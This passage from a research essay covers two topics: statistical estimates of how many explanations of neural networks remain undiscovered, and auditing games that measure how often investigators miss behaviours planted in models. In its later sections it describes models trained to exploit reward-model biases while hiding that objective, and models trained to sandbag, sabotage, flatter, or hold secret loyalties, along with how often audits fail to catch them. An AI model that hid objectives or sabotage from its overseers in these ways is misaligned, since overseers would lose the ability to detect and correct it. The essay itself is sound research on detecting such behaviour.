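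The autoencoder is not the only cause, because GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a guaranteed maximum for the gap between the reconstruction and the real activations, covering every input in a small region around a sentence. This maximum grew in later layers. They also found specific activations in those regions with increasingly large errors, so the growth was not just the result of a cautious calculation. Special training reduced the maximum by about 90% in one layer, but only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were then certain to remain.

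*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar approach to attention heads. In one example, a standard measure at a single input ranks one of two heads as less important. But when the input changes slightly, this is the head that follows a repeated word, and removing it makes the network less robust. A guarantee over a region of inputs covers such changes, though the region is tiny compared with everything a user might type.

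### Misfit and non-identifiability

The 2026 revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
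- **Mismatch:** the researchers measured something other than what they claim, for example that a probe can read a property from the activations, when the claim is that the network uses it.

The remainder, which is what an explanation leaves unexplained, measures how poorly the explanation fits. If the remainder is large, and not just because of pessimistic assumptions, the explanation is missing something. But even when the remainder is small, a rival explanation might fit equally well.

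*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". Suppose that one neuron determines whether it chooses "el", and that in the test sentences every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit the test data and leave nothing in it unexplained. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish between them.

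Testing an explanation on new inputs doesn't always reveal what it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher deletes either component, the network still gives the right answer on both possible inputs, so the circuits that contain only A, only B, or both all have no error. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the one with both components, which is the complete description, and leave a tie between the other two.

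A researcher who had thought only of A would report a circuit with a perfect score, and the score would not reveal B. She could discover the mistake by intervening on B. If she sets B to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. In larger networks, though, backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers often don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

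Compact proofs have the same limit. Suppose the adding network follows H3, so it stores *a* and *b* separately, and its later layer adds all three numbers exactly. A verifier based on H1 could use 100 checks to confirm that all pairs with the same sum contribute the same total. It could then use another 190 to try each of the 19 possible sums with each of the 10 values of *c*. After 290 checks instead of 1,000, it would correctly guarantee 100% accuracy, even though H1 is false.

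## Can the number of missing hypotheses be estimated?

Compact proofs and the other measures of fit are used to evaluate one explanation at a time, so they can't show how many rivals nobody has proposed. Ecologists have a similar problem with species they failed to catch, and they estimate the number from repeats. They have probably missed few species if nearly every animal in the traps belongs to a species they have already caught several times, and more if many species have turned up only once.

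Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, traces the unseen species problem to Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s. Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. Eriksson separates this from two other questions: how likely the next butterfly is to be a new species, and how many species exist in total. Researchers can ask all three questions about hypotheses, and the easiest to answer is how likely the next hypothesis is to be new.

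### The chance that the next proposal is new

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses only the number of draws $n$ and the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$:

$$P(\text{next draw is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose researchers in many labs send in 40 proposals about how a network works. The proposals contain 18 different hypotheses, of which 8 occur once, 4 twice, 3 three times and 3 five times. The chance that the next proposal contains a new hypothesis is then about 8/40, or 0.2.

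To see why, we can remove one of the 40 proposals at random and check whether its hypothesis appears among the other 39. It will be missing only if it is one of the 8 hypotheses that occur once, so the chance is 8/40. The hypothesis in a 41st proposal should be about as likely to be missing from the first 40. This reasoning treats the proposals as independent draws from one source, but it doesn't assume that all hypotheses are equally common.

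A chance of 0.2 could come from a few missing hypotheses that people propose fairly often or from thousands that they propose very rarely. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives the minimum number missing as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. In the example, this is 64/8 = 8. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, stresses that many more kinds could be missing.

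Corbet's question needs a forecast for a second sample. If the second sample is $r$ times as large as the first, the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new kinds is

$$r f_1 - r^2 f_2 + r^3 f_3 - \dots$$

For 20 more proposals, $r$ is 0.5 and the forecast is about 3.5 new hypotheses. But for 120 more, $r$ is 3 and the formula predicts 798 new hypotheses, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the estimate performs well when the second sample is no larger than the first but can become unstable when it is larger. Eriksson discusses more stable methods, but their range is also limited. Without an assumption about how common the rare kinds are, the largest $r$ for which any method can forecast reliably grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

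### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ animals and $m$ animals are in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the population is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team lists 12 hypotheses about a network and a second team lists 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hypotheses. If it also found half of all hypotheses, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hypotheses, so about 4 are missing.

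The estimate depends on who decides whether two hypotheses are the same. If a referee rules that one of the 6 shared hypotheses is two different ones, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated total rises to 24. The combined list then has 17 hypotheses, so the estimated number missing rises from 4 to 7. *The Rest is Silence* describes deciding what counts as a "species" as a crucial step in using these methods outside ecology. That decision is at least as hard for explanations of networks, because Sun and Toneva's test of whether two explanations are equivalent gives different answers depending on which alignment maps are permitted.

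The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that every hypothesis is equally easy to find. The invented cases below show the average results when these assumptions fail. Each team lists 12 hypotheses in every case.

| How the teams search | In common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds any hypothesis with chance 0.5 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Each finds 10 easy ones with chance 0.8 and 40 hard ones with chance 0.1 | 6.8 | 21 | 50 |
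| The second team takes some of its hypotheses from the first team's paper | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Both use a tool that can express only 24 of the hypotheses, and find half of those | 6 | 24 | 100 |
| Each is good at finding the 20 hypotheses that the other usually misses | 2 | 72 | 40 |

If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances that the first and second team find hypothesis $i$, and a bar means the average over all $N$ hypotheses, then the estimate comes out at about

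$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\overline{pq}} .$$

When both teams find the same hypotheses easy, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. This is likely in interpretability, because researchers learn from the same papers and use the same tools. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method gave promising results. Two teams that both train sparse autoencoders will agree more than two independent searches would, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many hypotheses are missing. When teams have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high, as in the last row, but this is probably much less common.

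### Evidence from software inspection

Reviewers of software documents have used capture–recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects is used to estimate how many they all missed. This use is much closer to the problem of missing hypotheses than counting butterflies is, because inspectors find defects by reading and thinking, and some defects are harder to notice than others.

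*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six estimators on documents with a known number of defects, combining the results of real inspectors into teams of two to six. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory. The best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low, and some of the others occasionally gave several times the true number. Estimates were better for larger teams, especially with estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

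One remedy is to correct the estimate using the error seen in earlier inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that such a correction improved their estimates. Briand and colleagues found that their own version had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed. For hypotheses about networks, any correction would need past cases in which somebody knew the complete list, and hardly any exist. Most circuits in language models have also been studied by fewer than four independent teams.

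### Hypotheses outside the searchers' reach

Better estimators can allow for hypotheses that are hard to find, but not for hypotheses that the searchers would never propose. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) illustrates this with the example of catching rabbits. If some rabbits are much harder to catch than others, no amount of data can rule out a large hidden population. It is still possible to calculate an estimate and an error bar, but both depend on an assumption about the uncaught rabbits.

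In a more extreme example from Eriksson, all the animals live in one cave, so explorers discover either all of them or none. Ideas can also be discovered together. Before Stander and colleagues thought of cosets, nobody would have listed an explanation of the permutation networks that involved them. Once they had the idea, they could write down a hypothesis for every subgroup. Nobody could have predicted this from the repeats among earlier proposals. Eriksson's own methods allow for dependence among the items on one list, but many of the results require a limit on how many items a single search can find.

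A language-model agent could end the shortage of data by supplying thousands of proposals, but they would not come from a wider range of sources. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate ideas, check them and train on the ones that pass. It shows that the Good–Turing estimate measures how much the current generator repeats itself, not how likely it is to produce a valid idea that nobody has found. If only 20 of an agent's 10,000 proposals occur just once, the agent has nearly run out of things to propose, but many explanations may remain unexplored. In the paper's model, training on accepted ideas can make this worse, because the generator may settle on its early successes and never produce valid ideas that it could have produced at the start. The estimate can also be misleadingly high if an agent keeps making new proposals by adding useless steps to old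 algorithms, since none of these is a serious alternative.

These estimates also differ from the probability of the catch-all hypothesis. A 0.2 chance that the next proposal is new would mean a 0.2 chance that the truth is missing only if people proposed each hypothesis exactly as often as it is likely to be true. In practice, they propose what is familiar. Darwin's contemporaries could have made hundreds of proposals about heredity, nearly all of them repeats, without making it likely that the list included modern genetics.

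*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) seems to be the closest published use of capture–recapture on explanations. It applies the method to causal attribution networks, which record what people think causes what. The resulting estimate covers only the causes that people are inclined to name, and these may not include the real one.

### How far do feature lists overlap?

The nearest thing to data on this question in interpretability comes from the feature lists of sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with a list of 32,768 entries. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. To compare two lists, they paired the entries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as the same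 feature if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1), both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back.

Two of the lists had only 42% of their features in common. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

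Paulo and Belrose don't use capture–recapture, but their figures can be used to test it. With 42% overlap between two lists of 32,768 features, the formula gives a total of about 78,000. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in a run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of one autoencoder's features would be absent from all eight others. The actual share was about 35%. At that share, the nine lists contain about 103,000 features that appear in only one list, which is already more than the estimated total. The assumption of equal chances is therefore badly wrong here, and the estimate from two lists is much too low, as it was for the software defects.

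The 35% is also a direct answer to the Good–Turing question, since it is the share of features in a ninth run that are still new, by this rule, after eight runs. The share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

But a new entry may not be a new discovery. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable tenth occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed.

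The researchers reproduced this in artificial data with known features. They gave 20 of 100 features directions that lay in one plane, and the autoencoders divided that plane differently each time. Those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. In a count of kinds, each new way of dividing the plane would register as a new kind. Some of the unstable features in GPT-2 may be of this sort, in which case the estimates above overstate how much of the network the lists miss. Gerasimov and colleagues add that this doesn't explain every unstable feature.

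The rule for matching features can change the estimate even more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on 500 million. If two features match whenever both sets of weights pair them, the lists share 67% of their features, and capture–recapture gives a total 1.5 times the length of one list. If the features' directions must also have a similarity of at least 0.7, the lists share 2.2%, and the total is 45 times the length of one list. The first rule is clearly too loose, since in another pair of autoencoders it matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. The second may be too strict, and nobody has a principled way to choose a rule in between.

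### Rare concepts and longer lists

Autoencoders disproportionately miss features that are rarely active. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine lists, and the least frequently active tended to appear in only one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey and say that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random seed changes.

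Larger sparse autoencoders recover some of what smaller ones miss. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a larger autoencoder had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) followed this up systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, comparing autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 entries on GPT-2 small. The larger one had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so it had missed that information altogether.

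The rest of the larger list mostly divided what the smaller one already had, either more finely or in a different way. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A short list might have three entries for colours and three for shapes. A longer one might have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs only one active entry instead of two. They also broke down a real feature, for Albert Einstein, into features for science, fame, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E.

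This undermines the idea of a total number of features. The number of butterfly species doesn't depend on the size of a naturalist's net, but the features an autoencoder lists change when it is allowed more of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of the features remained unstable even after training on up to 10 billion tokens.

Missing rare features may not matter much to someone who wants to summarize a network's ordinary behaviour. In Gerasimov's experiments, removing unstable features did far less harm to the network's predictions than removing stable ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each kind was active. But a developer looking for a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations needs the sort of feature these lists are most likely to lack, and that omission would barely affect an estimate weighted by frequency.

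### Circuits and algorithms

No published study appears to apply estimators of unseen kinds to circuits or to high-level algorithms, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. The data would be hard to get because research teams usually publish the explanation that passed their tests, not all the explanations they considered. If two teams each publish the same single explanation, then $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ are all 1, and the formula gives a total of 1, with nothing missing. It would have given this result if two teams had both published the matrix account of the permutation networks.

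Rerunning a program that searches for circuits would produce plenty of data, but circuits are probably the wrong thing to count, because Makou and colleagues' results suggest that many different circuits can be partial descriptions of one mechanism.

It would be fairly easy to test whether the estimators work for explanations at all. Méloux and colleagues have a complete list of the 45,543 ways to read their XOR network as logic gates. Someone could ask several people or agents to propose readings independently, estimate the total from the overlap, and compare the estimate with the true number. The estimate would probably be far too low, since people would favor the tidy readings, but the size of the error would be useful to know. An accurate estimate would only show that the method works within a fixed description language.

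### When does a failed search support a theory?

Researchers may not need to count the alternatives if they can argue that a thorough search would have found one. The philosopher Richard Dawid developed this idea for string theory, which physicists can't test directly at present. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) examines when a failure to find alternatives is evidence for a theory. According to the argument, scientists have a reason to believe a theory that meets certain desirable conditions if they have tried hard to find another that also meets them and failed.

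The failed search supports the theory indirectly, through the number of alternatives that exist. Let $Y$ be that number, $F$ the failure to find any of them, and $T$ the statement that the theory is right. If the search tells us nothing about the theory except through $Y$, then

$$P(T \mid F) = \sum_k P(T \mid Y=k)\,P(Y=k \mid F).$$

The failure to find alternatives raises the probability of the theory under three further conditions. We must be unsure how many alternatives there are, a search must be less likely to fail when there are more of them, and the theory must be less likely to be right when it has more alternatives.

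As with the catch-all's prior, the size of the effect depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no serious alternatives or four. It is right with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.2 if there are four, so its probability of being right before the search is 0.55.

| Chance of finding each alternative, if it exists | Probability of the theory after a failed search |
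|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 2% | 0.56 |
| Either 50% or 2%, equally likely | 0.67 |

In the bottom row, the failure could have occurred because there is nothing to find or because the problem is hard. The failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.64, so the theory receives much less support than it otherwise would have.

Dawid and colleagues' original proof assumes that the number of alternatives does not depend on how complex the problem is. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without this assumption. It still requires a search for alternatives to be less likely to fail, overall, when there are more of them, which can be false if hard problems have more alternatives. Suppose that an easy problem has one alternative, which a search would find half the time, and a hard problem has four, each with a 2% chance of being found.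 If the theory and each rival are equally likely to be right, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, a failed search lowers the theory's probability from 0.35 to 0.31, so the lack of known rivals is weak evidence against the theory.

*On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* objects that the argument shows only that a failed search gives some support, which may be negligible. The middle row of the table is an example. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s (2015) No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without new observations. Someone who is certain that every theory has infinitely many serious rivals can resist the argument, because they assign zero probability to any finite number and no failed search could change that.

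The worry about negligible support is the more serious one for interpretability. The argument works only if people have tried hard to find alternatives, and nobody has done that for most circuits in language models. More teams would help only if they looked for alternatives in different places.

The history of small networks also weakens the argument from the absence of rivals. A defender of the matrix account could have used the same argument until the coset account appeared. The absence of rivals is better evidence for the ρ-set account, at least for the networks that fit it, because several teams have since worked on closely related networks and had good reason to look for mistakes. Still, only a handful of groups have done this work.

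Researchers most need to know how likely their search was to find an alternative if there was one. They can't learn this from a failed search, but they can measure it by planting a known mechanism in a network and counting how often investigators find it.

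## How often do investigators miss a mechanism that was planted?

Researchers usually measure this with an auditing game. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

In most games, the organisers plant a behaviour or a goal rather than an algorithm. Training produces some mechanism for it, which the organisers usually don't know either. The investigators win by naming the behaviour, which is easier than explaining the network. An investigator could discover that a model has a hidden preference for Italian food without learning how the network stores it.

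### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, and the planted objective was to exploit these biases and hide that the language model was doing so.

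*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending a film. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and for concealing its objective, but left five biases out. In the replication, the model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than separate habits.

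One of the four human teams in the original game failed to find the objective. That is a miss rate of 25%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result can't show how often people miss hidden objectives in general.

Automated investigators can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic ran many more than four, so either the agents must have failed in similar ways or the pooling must have lost some right answers. Anthropic had also used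 this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

A small change in training can make a hidden objective much harder to find. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained. The researchers still found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. But they didn't run a game, so they don't know whether investigators would have recognized what the feature meant.

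### Miss rates across 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested investigators on many more models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes only the known tests. They made four versions of each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then using one of two methods to train it not to confess.

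The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten captured the planted behaviour. The miss rate is then

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{runs with a correct guess}}{\text{all runs}} .$$

With 16 runs on each of the 56 models, this gives 896 runs for each set of tools.

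| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Many varied questions with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% | 69.1% |
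| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The three best tools all use a helper model to write the varied inputs, and none needs access to the network's internals. Interpretability tools helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour was trained in with documents and the weaker method was used to keep the model from confessing. With the stronger method, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so investigators cannot apply a single miss rate to a new model.

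Some behaviours are also much harder to find than others, so an average success rate can make repeated failure look less likely than it is. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16. These two success rates average 50%, and if every run had that chance of success, ten independent runs would all fail only 0.1% of the time. At the observed rates, ten runs would almost never all miss the first behaviour but would all miss the second 52% of the time. The average chance of missing a behaviour in all ten runs is therefore 26%. Capture–recapture estimates can be too low for the same reason.

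Better tools can help investigators find some planted mechanisms they would otherwise miss. For the bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14.

A miss rate also needs to be read alongside the number of false alarms, because an investigator could avoid every miss by suspecting everything. AuditBench does not penalize an agent for getting nine out of ten guesses wrong. The agents would have missed more if they had been limited to one guess.

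### Never proposed, or proposed and rejected

An investigator can miss a behaviour because she never thinks of it, or because she thinks of it and wrongly rejects it. If $q$ is the chance that she proposes the right hypothesis and $r$ is the chance that she keeps it once proposed, then

$$\text{miss rate} = (1-q) + q(1-r).$$

The chat-only agent's miss rate of 64.5% could come from $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.71$, in which case the agent mostly needs more ideas, or from $q = 0.71$ and $r = 0.5$, in which case it mostly needs better tests. Only the first term, $1-q$, measures unconceived alternatives.

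Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues provide some evidence about which failure is more common. They had a second model, which knew the planted behaviour, judge whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of it. This distinguishes a tool that found nothing from an agent that overlooked what the tool had found. In one case, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed to the model that cheats on tests, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another, transcript summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents put this down to sycophancy. In both cases the agents had the evidence but didn't think of the right hypothesis. The researchers don't report how many of the misses were like this, so $q$ and $r$ remain unknown.

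Other games give the investigators the hypothesis at the start. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigators knew that some models might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, but they could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Because they already had the hypothesis, their errors were all in judging which models it applied to. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and a single team of investigators are too few to estimate a rate.

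An auditing agent can also detect planted behavior and then leave it out of its final report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it condensed about 2,100 conversations into one report. The auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the process would catch models that conceal their sabotage.

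In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tests of a model's answers never exposed its hidden loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured. The obstacle seems to have been coming up with the right hypothesis.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is usually the easy part. They took four cases in which an interpretability tool had revealed why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered English questions in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the right cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. They expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce an approximately correct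 hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses.

The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with AuditBench. Karvonen's models were told about the odd behaviour and had to guess its cause, whereas AuditBench's agents had to find the behaviour first. All four causes were also ones that people had already recognized and put into words, as any cause in the test had to be.

### Networks with a built-in algorithm

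Researchers need networks whose algorithm they know to test whether a method finds the right one. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues described in 2023, compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network is certain to run the program, but it looks little like a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero and its features never share neurons.

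In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic versions. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to a component of a new network. During training, they made interchange interventions on both the algorithm and the network, and rewarded the network for responding as the algorithm did. An earlier form of this training did only this, and components outside the planned circuit often ended up influencing the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in those components and penalized any change in the output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on indirect object identification.

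They used 16 of the Tracr-based networks to compare five programs that search for circuits. A program scored well if it ranked the real connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison that relied partly on circuits people had found by hand was inconclusive about which was better. A fast method based on gradients (estimates of how a small change would affect the output) did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

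Some of these differences may come from how the researchers planted the algorithms. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because training continued until every test intervention gave the right result. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on gradients.

The answer key is also not fully certain. If someone trained the adding network this way to follow H1, it could follow H3 instead and still pass the training, because the two hypotheses agree on every swap of the whole site. So the organisers can be fairly sure which components matter, but less sure what each one computes. Gupta and colleagues also found that setting components outside the circuit to zero could change the output, and they acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true. Tracr's compiled networks avoid this problem because their makers wrote the weights to match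 the program.

The search programs only have to pick out connections, while Khan and colleagues' language-model agents had to propose an algorithm. The agents made mistakes even on small networks with simple algorithms, so they would probably miss more in a language model.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Organisers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning often reveals the topic of those examples, even on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data weakened these traces.

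In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used different training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still detected a quirk much better after some training methods than others.

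The most realistic way to plant a quirk was to work it into the data from the model's original training, as if it had been there from the start. The tools often had more trouble with these models than with ordinary fine-tuned ones. They did far worse still on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. But no training method made planted behaviours consistently easier or harder to find across all quirks, tools and types of model, so investigators can't simply adjust a measured miss rate for the method used.

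*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that every model with a planted mechanism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has natural outputs and activations. These checks would rule out some of the most artificial models, but a natural-looking model can still contain a mechanism that is easier to find than one that arose by itself.

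Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. One language model gave the wrong range for a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. It gave the range as 2 to 9, when the function actually returned numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake only once in 30 answers after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the error.

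The researchers collected over a thousand such edits for this model. An agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had helped in auditing games, but none improved these predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no setting they tried raised the agent's score by more than 0.004.

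A planted behaviour may be easy to spot because it appears in the activations as something foreign to the conversation. A natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the cause led to the behaviour.

This is good evidence that success in auditing games may not carry over, but the comparison isn't exact. The agents already had a candidate cause and only had to judge it, so the experiment tested $r$ more than $q$. The researchers also did not let the agents intervene on the network, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. A tool could fail in this experiment and still help someone discover a behaviour she had not suspected.

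Methods developed on planted behaviours sometimes find natural ones too. An agent that Anthropic built to search for troubling behaviours found 7 of 10 that had been planted. It also found several natural behaviours of Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss", though nobody knows how many other natural behaviours it missed.

### Why the real miss rate is probably higher

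Somebody has to think of a behaviour before planting it, so every planted behaviour is one that people can conceive. Let $c$ be the share of natural mechanisms that the investigators could conceive at all, and $m'$ the miss rate for those. If they miss all the others, the overall miss rate is

$$M = 1 - c(1-m').$$

If $m'$ equals the 42% miss rate of the best tool in AuditBench, investigators who could conceive every natural mechanism would miss 42% of them. Investigators who could conceive only 70% would miss 59% of all natural mechanisms. Auditing games can at best estimate $m'$, and they provide no evidence about $c$. When investigators cannot yet conceive a mechanism, as with the cosets before Stander and colleagues, the miss rate is 100% until someone has the idea.

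Investigators in a game also know there is something to find. In AuditBench every model has a planted behaviour, so an agent that finds nothing has a reason to keep looking. Someone studying an ordinary network has much less reason to continue once they have a circuit that passes its tests. Fine-tuning also leaves traces that make the planted behaviours easier to find.

There are also good reasons to think these tests overstate how often investigators miss natural mechanisms. Organisers often train their models to hide the planted behaviour, whereas most natural mechanisms are not concealed. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that come to do so by accident. AuditBench's investigator was also a small model on a tight budget. With more time and the strongest models of late 2026, investigators would probably miss fewer of the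 same behaviours. If Karvonen and colleagues are right about how quickly frontier models can guess a cause, $c$ may be close to 1 for behaviours that someone has already noticed.

These objections show that a measured miss rate could be too high for ordinary behaviours. With $c$ at 70%, though, investigators would have to find more than 83% of the natural mechanisms they can conceive to match the 58% that the best tool found in AuditBench. The objections matter little for mechanisms that nobody has thought of, because more time and better tools help only if they lead someone to the missing idea.

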